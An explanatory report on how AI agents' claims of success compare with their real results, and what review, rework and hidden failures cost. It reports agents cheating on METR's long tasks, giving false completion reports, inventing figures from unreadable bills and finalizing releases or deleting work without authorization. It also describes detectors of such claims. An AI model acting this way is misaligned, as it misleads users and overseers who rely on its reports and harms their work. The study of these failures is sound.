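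The review conditions also differed from ordinary work. The projects' automatic checks were unavailable, the issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognized a human patch. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better.

In an earlier study, METR itself reviewed one model's code on 18 much larger tasks. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. There too, agents did substantially worse under human review of the whole result than on the tests.

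The gap may help explain why AI slowed experienced developers down in METR's 2025 trial. The best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers would have sent back many of the resulting patches, the slowdown is a little less surprising.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

Customer-service benchmarks have a similar problem because they usually check the final state of a database, not what the agent did or said along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined successes on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Three models served simulated airline and retail customers, attempting each task four times.

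GPT-5 then acted as an LLM judge, with access to the company's rules and the full record of each conversation. It checked whether the agent had:

- followed the company's rules,
- described those rules correctly,
- done what it told the customer it had done,
- reported prices and other data accurately,
- respected the customer's wishes, and
- answered the customer's questions.

One violation was enough to disqualify a success. By this standard, between 27% and 78% of the successes were "corrupt".

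| Model and domain | Success rate on the benchmark | Success rate with no violations | Share of successes disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

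The stricter standard changed the ranking. Mistral beat Kimi in retail on the ordinary score but fell well behind once violations counted. The agents also looked much less consistent under the stricter standard. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without any violation on only 24%.

The judge's decisions seem fairly reliable. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 disqualified airline successes by hand and confirmed between 94% and 95% of them for each model. They checked only conversations the judge had flagged, so their review does not show how many violations the judge missed.

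Some successes were disqualified for errors other than breaking a procedure. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common fault was taking an action that the rules did not allow, while Mistral's was getting data wrong, for instance by miscalculating a refund or inventing flight details. The standard also treats all violations alike, so a slip in describing a minor rule counts as much as a forbidden cancellation. A company would probably accept more of these conversations than the stricter standard does.

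Cao and colleagues also found a few successes that were artifacts of the benchmark. In some conversations, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the exchange in the same message, so the agent passed without having the chance to carry it out.

Corrupt successes do not overlap with the false successes Advani counted in tau2-bench, because the database was wrong in the false successes. A company could have both kinds. A database check would catch a missing refund, but it would not catch false information about the next refund given to a customer who had received the right one. That customer may call again, and the call would belong in the cleanup cost.

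### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known benchmark result is the time horizon, which measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the agent is likely to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may finish a task that takes an expert two hours in a fraction of that time, though people often misread the time horizon as how long an agent can work alone.

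METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR (2026) fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is 10 hours and β is 1, it has a 67% chance on a five-hour task and a 33% chance on a 20-hour one.

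The time horizon estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks, and METR has few of those. If an agent fails them, its success curve crosses 50% within the range of task lengths. If it passes them, the data barely limit how far out the crossing point can be. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its tasks at the time.

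### When cheating counts as success

Cheating on a few long tasks can therefore change the result enormously. METR searches for it with language models and keywords, and several people then review the runs that this turns up. Its normal practice is to count a run with cheating as a failure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model that it had tested in the same set-up, and published the time horizon under three rules:

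| How METR treated runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not meaningful with these tasks |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best models of the time.

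The choice of rule also affects the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas the highest estimate would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. gentic.news reports about 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure and 13 when it counts as success, which puts GPT-5.4 either well behind Opus 4.6 or about level with it.

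Counting these runs as failures may underrate an agent's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Excluding them avoids assuming that the agent would have failed, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures seems right for a productivity estimate, since a user who needed the work done would not have received it. The rate of cheating on a benchmark may still differ from the rate in ordinary work. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate, and an office task may offer fewer shortcuts, or nobody may be looking for them.

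Some cheating may also go unnoticed at first. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) describes runs on long tasks that appeared successful until it found that the agent had cheated.

### The trend after correction

METR published its latest estimates on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year.

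Corrections to the level of a time horizon often have little effect on its growth. If the human times were all twice as long as they should be, every agent's time horizon would be too, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data with various allowances for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves changed more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

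METR (2026) got a similar result when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

An error that grows over time can distort the trend more. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time. Undetected cheating could also affect it if newer models cheat more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings. At METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress.

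The evidence from SWE-bench Verified is less clear. In the maintainer study, test scores and merge rates both rose, but merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly. That difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that were the best available when released. The study is too small to establish how much of the improvement disappears under review.

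Progress on work that tests can check may also be a poor guide to progress on other work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems with automatic tests, but rewarding good judgment in choosing what to study is much harder.

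*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap at Epoch AI. Six models attempted tasks from the organization's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### Comparing the result with a professional's

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses a standard closer to what a client would apply. It gives agents freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and counts how often evaluators judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the professional's. This makes it harder for an agent to succeed by satisfying a narrow test, though it depends on the evaluators noticing what is wrong.

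The best agent initially scored only 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Scores started far lower under this demanding standard than on the coding benchmarks, but they have still risen very quickly.

The time an agent saves depends on how long its results take to judge as well as on its success rate, so even 41.3% is not an estimate of time saved. Suppose that a project takes a freelancer ten hours, and that a client who tries an agent first needs one hour to judge the result. The client keeps the result if it is as good as a professional's and otherwise hires the freelancer. With a success rate of 2.5%, the average project takes 10.75 hours of human time, so trying the agent wastes time. At 41.3%, it takes about 6.9 hours, a speedup of 1.5. But if judging the result takes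 five hours, the average at the same success rate rises to about 10.9 hours, which is longer than hiring the freelancer directly.

This example assumes that the client always judges correctly and that a result below the professional's standard is worthless. A client who could repair a nearly finished project in an hour would save more time.

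## What do hidden failures cost, and are agents still worth it?

Once developers catch a false claim, they can usually correct it within minutes, and agents often remain cheaper than people even when the cost of review and rework is included. But the evidence for both points comes mainly from failures that people found. Failures that stay hidden may cost much more, and a few very expensive ones could cancel the savings from thousands of ordinary tasks.

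### Repairs after a user objects

The most direct measurements come from Yang and colleagues, who traced 286 of the cases where an agent admitted a problem after a user challenged its report. Dealing with the problem took an average of 12.71 minutes of recorded time. The median was 5.57 minutes, and a tenth of the cases took more than 32.31 minutes. Users needed 4.29 turns on average, and the agent made about 35 tool calls.

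The average is more than twice the median because some repairs took a long time. The slowest tenth of the cases must account for at least a quarter of the recorded time.

Even a small mistake could take several steps to correct. After the agent miscounted the to-do items, the user questioned the total, and the agent recounted the files and corrected the project's status file. The correction then went through a pull request, and the user downloaded the updated code.

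The recorded time covers only the periods when the agent was responding or running tools. It leaves out the gaps between the agent's answer and the user's next message, when the user may be reading the answer, testing the feature or thinking about what went wrong. Including those gaps could also have counted breaks unrelated to the task. If users did other work while the agent ran, they didn't lose all of the recorded time.

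If each user turn takes two minutes of attention, the average case would take about nine minutes of the user's time when they work on something else while the agent runs, or 21 minutes when they watch throughout. The earlier worked example used a repair time of 90 minutes per false success, which gave a speedup of 1.5. With 21-minute repairs, the speedup would be 2.8.

However, that would be too optimistic for hidden failures, because the users in these cases still had the conversation in front of them and knew which claim to question. Somebody who finds the same fault a month later may first have to work out which change caused it. Yang and colleagues could trace only problems that the user noticed and the agent admitted. Some of the worst sessions may be missing, because developers who abandon their work may leave no public log. In 28 of the 286 cases, gaps in the records made part of the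 time impossible to count.

False reports may also reduce users' trust in an agent. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of this difference may come from the failures themselves, because software that doesn't work is frustrating even when the agent is honest about it.

Tang and colleagues classified the damage from the 16,118 problems they collected, which include false reports and every other kind of complaint. Of these, 90.50% wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did not damage the system. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. A language model assigned these labels and agreed with human experts on the severity of only 64% of the problems in a test sample, so the percentages are approximate.

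The low rate of damage depends partly on attentive users. Only 9.33% of the problems were visibly resolved in the conversation. Of those, the agent fixed 91.49% after the developer objected and just 3% without prompting. The same mistakes could do more damage when an agent works in the background and nobody is there to object.

### Finishing code that passes its tests

Code that passes its tests can still need work before a project merges it. In *Research Update* (2025), the study of 18 larger tasks mentioned earlier, METR reviewed 15 pull requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large open-source projects and found none ready to merge. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to finish each one. For the four that passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes and the minimum was 15. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks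 by hand.

All four passing pull requests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one was missing part of the main function. The averages imply an average repair time of about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. If that is right, even failed code gave the maintainers a useful start.

The estimates probably overstate the total time saved. They leave out the time spent writing instructions, and METR's researchers could see what was missing by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version, which a developer doing the repair would not have. The tasks came from METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down. METR calls the estimates very rough, and they are for a model that is now far behind the best.

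METR has not published a newer figure for repair time. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR's maintainer review described earlier, leaves the comparison of how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch to future research. Even when METR counted any passing patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the agents' adjusted success rates were about half their benchmark scores, which suggests that the remaining work was often more than minor cleanup. The patches were small, though, so even a substantial repair may have been quick.

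### Office workers who redo AI-made work

Outside programming, most evidence on rework comes from surveys. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) calls the polished but unhelpful work in the BetterUp survey described earlier "workslop". BetterUp reports that 40% of the workers surveyed had received workslop in the past month, and 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time.

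BetterUp put the cost of workslop at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. The annual total applies the $186 only to the 40% who received workslop, so the average across all employees is about $74 a month. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* gives the $186 as a cost per worker, which makes the problem look two and a half times as large.

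Even the lower figure is hard to interpret as a cost of AI. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers calculated it from respondents' own salaries and estimates of lost time. If we count only the extra time compared with work done without AI, which BetterUp puts at about 20 minutes per incident, the annual cost for the 10,000-person company falls from $9 million to less than $2 million.

The survey also lacks a baseline. As Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out, employees wrote poor memos and slide decks long before they had AI. A company would need to know how much time people used to spend fixing them. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out effects on morale and trust, and recipients can't report errors that they never noticed.

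A later survey by Workday (2026), a business software company, asked about savings as well as rework. Workday announced that rework uses up nearly 40% of the time AI saves, and the full report, *Beyond Productivity*, puts the share at roughly 37%. At that rate, someone who saves five hours a week would lose just under two to rework and keep a little over three, so AI would still save time on average. Workday also found that only 14% of employees consistently get net-positive outcomes from AI. That must be a stricter standard than saving time on average, so it would be misleading to conclude that AI wastes time for the other 86%.

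Channel Insider's *Why AI Productivity Gains Disappear into Rework* reports that Workday surveyed 3,200 active AI users at organizations with more than $100 million in annual revenue, which excludes people who had tried AI and given up. Both halves of the calculation are also self-reported, and METR's first trial showed how unreliable such estimates can be. Workday and BetterUp sell products or services to employers who worry about these problems. Their surveys are good evidence that rework is common, but weak evidence of how much it costs. They also cover all AI tools, not just agents.

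### What review and rework add to the price

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark shows how little a model's price may matter once people review its work. Each task in the subset used for the calculation would cost $361 by hand, based on the hours that experts reported and median wages. GPT-5 produced its version for about 76 cents. In the review-and-redo calculation described earlier, Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of an expert's review at $86:

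cost per task = model's bill + review + (1 − *w*) × cost by hand

Here *w* is the share of the model's deliverables that graders preferred to the human version. Applying the formula to four OpenAI models gives these costs:

| Who does the first draft | Share preferred to the expert's version | Model's bill | Review | Redoing the rest | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, without AI | – | – | – | – | $361 |
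| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $86 | $316 | $402 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $86 | $256 | $342 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $86 | $234 | $321 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $86 | $220 | $307 |

GPT-4o was the cheapest model to run, but using it made the work 11% more expensive than doing it by hand. Asking it to try again was worse, because an expert would have to review eight deliverables on average to get one worth keeping, which would take more than twice as long as doing the task by hand. GPT-5 cost ten times as much as GPT-4o but saved $54 per task compared with an expert working alone, and its price reduced that saving by less than a dollar.

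The calculation overstates the cost of using the models, partly because it includes a complete redo even when the deliverable needs only a small repair. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version, and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In most of the others, the work was acceptable but weaker than the human version, and in 23% the new rater preferred GPT-5's. If a company redid only the unfit deliverables, it would redo at most 18% of all tasks, and the cost would fall to about $151.

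Review might also cost less than $86. That figure comes from graders who had not seen the task before and were comparing at least two deliverables. A manager who had set the task might need half as long, which would reduce GPT-5's total from $307 to $264. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the cost of reviewing people's work, which companies often do too.

Other simplifications make the models look better than they are. The formula leaves out the time it takes to write the instructions, and GDPval's instructions were detailed. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it had to work out what context it needed.

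The formula also multiplies averages, which ignores that models lost more often on longer tasks. Suppose a model's work is good enough 60% of the time on a $100 task and 20% of the time on a $600 task. The average task costs $350 and the average failure rate is 60%, and multiplying these gives $210 of rework per task. The real figure is $260, because the model fails more often on the more expensive task. The published ratios match the result of multiplying averages, so they probably overstate the savings.

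### Agents and freelancers on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three freelancers worked on each task. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands, which ran with two different models.

On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and the prices cover every attempt, including failed ones.

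Some of the failures were hard to see. One task required an agent to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. The agent couldn't read the images, so it invented plausible numbers and delivered the file without mentioning the problem. In another task, an agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. Those reports were public, so the substitution may have done no harm, but with private documents the agent could easily have used the wrong data.

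Suppose an agent costs $2.39 per attempt, succeeds half the time, and leaves a freelancer to redo its failures for $24.79 each. The average cost is $14.79 per task before anyone checks the work, so the agent saves money only if checking costs less than $10 per task. A person can test a small website for less than that. But catching the invented bill figures would require comparing the spreadsheet with every bill, which might take almost as long as entering the numbers. The invented figures were plausible, so a quick look probably wouldn't reveal them.

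Wang, Shao and colleagues also found that freelancers who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those who did not, while those who had it do the whole task worked 17.7% slower. They attribute the slowdown partly to checking and debugging. This result needs caution because only about a quarter of the 48 human workflows used AI, and a quarter of those, or about three, used it for the whole task. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and the researchers suspect that those who delegated everything had less expertise.

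These 2025 agents used models that are now well behind the best. Newer agents should need less rework, judging by the steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores described earlier.

### Which tasks stay cheaper

GDPval and the freelancer example lead to the same rule. If a person checks every result and redoes the rejected ones from scratch, the agent saves money when

(agent's bill + cost of checking) / cost by hand < share of results accepted

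For GPT-5 on GDPval, the left side is 24% and the right side is 39%. GPT-4o failed the test because its acceptance rate was only 12.5%. The rule assumes the checker catches every failure. If some get through, their later cost also belongs on the left side, as in the cost formula given earlier.

Agents are therefore most likely to save money on short, well-specified tasks that are much quicker to check than to do. On GDPval, GPT-5 did best on tasks that take people less than two hours. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that agents were good at steps that a short program can do reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet or building a simple web page. When one agent failed at a data-analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders, a person gathered the files for it. The agent then completed the analysis, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person took alone.

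The savings shrink or disappear when the checker has to repeat most of the work, as with the scanned bills. Long tasks are also less promising because they fail more often and take more work to redo. The same code may be worth more in a small private project than in the large open-source ones that METR studied, where missing tests or documentation can prevent a merge.

The worker's skill can matter as much as the task. Lijo's review of earlier trials includes a study of customer-support staff in which AI helped less-skilled workers resolve 30% more cases per hour with better quality, while the most skilled worked little or no faster and their quality fell slightly. In another trial, physicians took about two minutes longer per case with AI but reasoned better. A comparison of labor costs would show a loss, though a hospital might gladly pay for the better reasoning. These trials tested AI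 assistants, not agents, but an employer has to make the same comparison for either.

Sometimes the cheapest choice is not to review the work. Lijo had one AI model draft financial briefs and another check them, then compared this with a stronger model working alone. The version with a separate check cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long, but neither method let any errors through. The drafting model had made no mistakes in 140 briefs, which suggests an error rate below 2.1%. At the costs Lijo assumed, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The briefs drew on 20 sets of company filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 unrelated briefs would be. Lijo could justify skipping the review only because somebody had already checked many briefs.

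### Rare and expensive failures

An average cost per task can be badly wrong if a few failures are extremely expensive. Suppose an agent saves $54 per task, as GPT-5 did in the GDPval calculation, but one task in 2,000 causes a loss of $200,000. The expected loss is $100 per task, so the company would do better without the agent. There is a 78% chance that a study of 500 tasks would include no such failure, in which case the measured saving would be the full $54. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 tasks without a serious failure.

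Tang and colleagues found 11 problems whose damage was hard to reverse. That is 0.07% of the problems developers raised, and about one per 1,900 sessions. In one case, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. In another, an agent finalized a software release without confirmation. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, compared with about 3% of the problems that were easy to reverse. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, because the language model that labeled the problems often got their severity wrong. Tang and colleagues also didn't estimate what the damage cost.

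GDPval gives a higher rate for a different kind of failure. Raters judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is at most 1.8% of all its deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of such mistakes out of their calculation, but we can estimate the cost that would cancel the savings. A company that used every deliverable without review would save about $360 per task, so it would lose money if each catastrophic deliverable cost more than about $20,000. If the company reviewed everything and missed a tenth of them, the limit would rise only to about $30,000, because review takes up most of the saving.

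A bad slide deck will rarely cost that much, but a wrong diagnosis easily could. People make catastrophic mistakes too, and a fair comparison would subtract the cost of theirs. Patwardhan and colleagues rated only GPT-5's losing deliverables this way, so the human rate of such mistakes is unknown.

The time needed to repair a false success is a poor guide to the harm it can do. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix for a project's release process and reported that it was "already on that PR". But that pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged code did not include it. Getting such a fix into the right place may take only a few minutes, but if it was meant to close a security hole, the project could remain exposed for weeks while everyone believed it was safe.

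In most of the 11 hard-to-reverse cases, the agent did something the developer had not authorized. A company could prevent some of these by requiring a person to approve releases and deletions, which would add far less work than reviewing everything the agent does. Such a rule would not have helped with the missing fix, because the agent had permission to push it and was wrong only about where the fix had gone.

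## Can success claims be checked automatically?

Software can catch many false success claims, most reliably when it can inspect the finished work and has a clear statement of what the user wanted. Language models that only read the transcript of a session have done much worse, although one that compared each claim with the agent's records did well on coding reports.

### What each kind of check can see

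Suppose a company asks an agent to read 50 invoices, enter their totals in a database and report back. An end-state check compares the database with the correct totals. It finds a missing total whatever the agent reports, but somebody has to supply the correct totals. If the agent also claims to have read the payment terms, the check can't show whether it did.

A checker can compare an agent's claim with the log of its actions. If the agent claims to have read all 50 invoices but the log shows that it opened only 30, the claim is false. However, the log may show that the agent saved the totals without showing that another program later overwrote them.

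An LLM judge that reads the transcript needs no answer key and can assess whether the agent understood the request. However, its only evidence is the transcript, which includes the agent's own description of its work.

| Check | Needs | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | Access to the result and a way to recognize a correct one | Missing or wrong results, however confident the report | Skipped steps, broken procedures, requirements nobody wrote a test for |
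| Comparison with the action record | A full log of actions and their results | Claims about steps the agent never took | Problems that left no trace in the log |
| LLM judge reading the transcript | The conversation | Misunderstood requests, admitted failures, visible errors | False claims that the transcript makes plausible |

A good evaluation can combine code checks with LLM judges. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 35 simulated services such as email and payments. Code checked the final databases, and LLM judges compared the agent's changes and final message with reference answers. Another judge checked whether the agent had followed its instructions. In the tasks with special instructions, 30.6% of the failed attempts passed every check of the result and the message but broke an instruction, so an end-state check alone would have missed them.

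The judges in *MultiVerse* agreed with human reviewers in 92% to 100% of the audited cases, depending on the check. They had a large advantage over a judge that reads only a transcript because they could see the actual changes and a reference answer, which is rarely available in ordinary work.

Scoring the result and the report separately can also reveal useful work that an agent fails to report. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents in simulated homes. Two models each left the home in the right state in about 40% of episodes. The first also reported the result correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, but the second did so in only 17.4%, often because it ran out of steps before reporting anything. Counting only the second model's reports would have missed more than half of the tasks it completed.

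### Why confident language misled LLM judges

Advani tested whether LLM judges could find the false successes in tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) judged whether the agent had completed the task in conversations from a set of 295, and reported their confidence.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1.

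The highest score for any judge was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached after Advani removed the agent's final message. In other variants, Advani gave the judge a checklist, told it to go through the conversation turn by turn, or removed everything the agent had written. Sonnet scored only 0.632 even when it received the benchmark's own task specification, including the expected actions.

Confident closing language seems to be part of the reason. After failing to issue a refund, one agent may say the refund "has been processed", while another says it couldn't issue it. Both failed, but the judges rated the second agent as more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of such pairs. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the final message, or all of the agent's own words, helped the judges only a little.

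Simple text classifiers did better. The simplest counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to uncommon ones, and learns from labeled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks they had not been trained on, three kinds of classifier scored between 0.83 and 0.85. Advani had labeled the false successes by searching for phrases such as "successfully", so a classifier might only have learned to spot those phrases. However, removing the 30 most useful words and phrases from one classifier lowered its score by only 0.001.

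The setup somewhat favored the classifiers, which had trained on thousands of conversations from the same benchmark, while the judges had seen no examples. One of Advani's comparisons also exaggerates the difference. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But going by the published figures, false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have found little more than a fifth of them by flagging only 10% of its set.

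The classifier would still be useful for deciding which claims a person should check. At tau2-bench's failure rate, checking the 10% of claims it flags would reduce the share of false claims among unchecked claims from 7% to about 2%, though half of the flags would be false alarms.

A classifier may do worse in a new setting because it relies on the vocabulary of its training data. When Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the average score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, close to the best judge's. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score back to about 0.79 to 0.83. A company would therefore have to establish the true outcome of at least 100 conversations to expect that performance.

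Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, where their best AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.95 for a classifier. This is weak evidence against the judges. Every run in that comparison had failed, so a perfect judge of completion would have had no reason to rank one above another. The classifier had learned to separate false claims of success from admitted failures, which is possible just by reading the status the agent recorded.

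All five judges were older models, and newer ones may do better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on recordings of agents using phone apps. On three sets of tasks, the best judge was right between 88% and 95% of the time. These accuracies are not comparable with AUROC. The judges also saw screenshots, which may show the result directly. Judges rejected some real successes, for example when an agent changed a setting but nothing on the screen showed it.

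### Comparing each claim with the records

Yang and colleagues, whose study of coding reports supplied many of the earlier examples, built a checker called FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete work report and the records from before the report, but nothing the user said afterwards. It then works in three steps:

1. It picks out the statements in the report that the records could support or contradict.
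2. It compares each one with the records, looking for the kinds of error that the researchers had found in real sessions. For a claim of completion, it checks which parts of the task the agent finished.
3. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The model could search the records, but the prompt did not tell it what to look for. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

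| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The average slightly overstates how well FaithDetector does the harder job of detecting unfaithful claims, since its F1 was 88.91% for those and 97.21% for faithful ones. The published rates imply that the set contained 484 unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the plain prompt caught 289 and raised 78.

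For instance, FaithDetector caught the false "infinite scroll" claim described earlier, which the plain prompt missed. In one of its false alarms, it flagged a report that installing a package had created a file. The human annotators accepted the report because the file had been absent before the installation and the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector required a listing that showed the file afterwards.

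Yang and colleagues caution that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors, which would make its score too high. They also did not test whether the improvement came from the list of known errors or just from going through the report claim by claim.

The 93% and 0.65 figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show a large improvement in LLM judges between the two studies. Advani's judges ranked whole conversations by whether a task had succeeded, whereas FaithDetector gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether the records supported individual claims. The measures, the models and the kind of work also differed. Coding records contain test results and file contents that can settle many claims, while a customer-service transcript may contain less evidence. Both approaches would have to be run on the same sessions to learn which is better.

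FaithDetector can also give a correct verdict without knowing whether the work succeeded. For the plugin tested only against a mock client, the records can show that the agent's promise of a normal start went beyond the test, but not that the plugin would hang. Conversely, a log can look fine when the result is wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that an entry marked as completed does not show that the files ended up in the right state.

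### Having another agent test the result

A checker can also run its own tests on the finished work. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reading transcripts, using recordings of agents that had attempted each of 89 command-line tasks five times. In 36 of the tasks, some attempts had passed and others had failed, and a checker had to pick one that passed. A judge that read the transcripts chose correctly in 24 of these tasks, while a system that used the same model but tested the results chose correctly in 30.

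In that system, one language model writes the list of requirements without seeing the agent's report, so the agent can't lower the standard by describing an easier task. Other models choose tests, run them on the files the agent left, and review the evidence. If only the action record supports a result, the system labels the result unverified.

The advantage may be smaller than six tasks. A different transcript judge, running on another model, was right in about 28 cases. Sun and colleagues also gave credit when any of the attempts tied for first place had passed. This probably helps a system that sorts attempts into five broad verdicts more than one that gives numerical scores.

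The system tested the results but still misjudged six tasks. In two, it accepted a failed attempt because its tests used the state the agent had left as the standard. In two others, it applied a requirement too literally and rejected the only correct attempt. In the remaining two, it could not run the decisive test. When the system ran alongside a working agent, the job took about ten times as long, though the number of tasks solved rose from 63 to 73 out of 87. Some of that gain may come from the extra computing rather than better checking.

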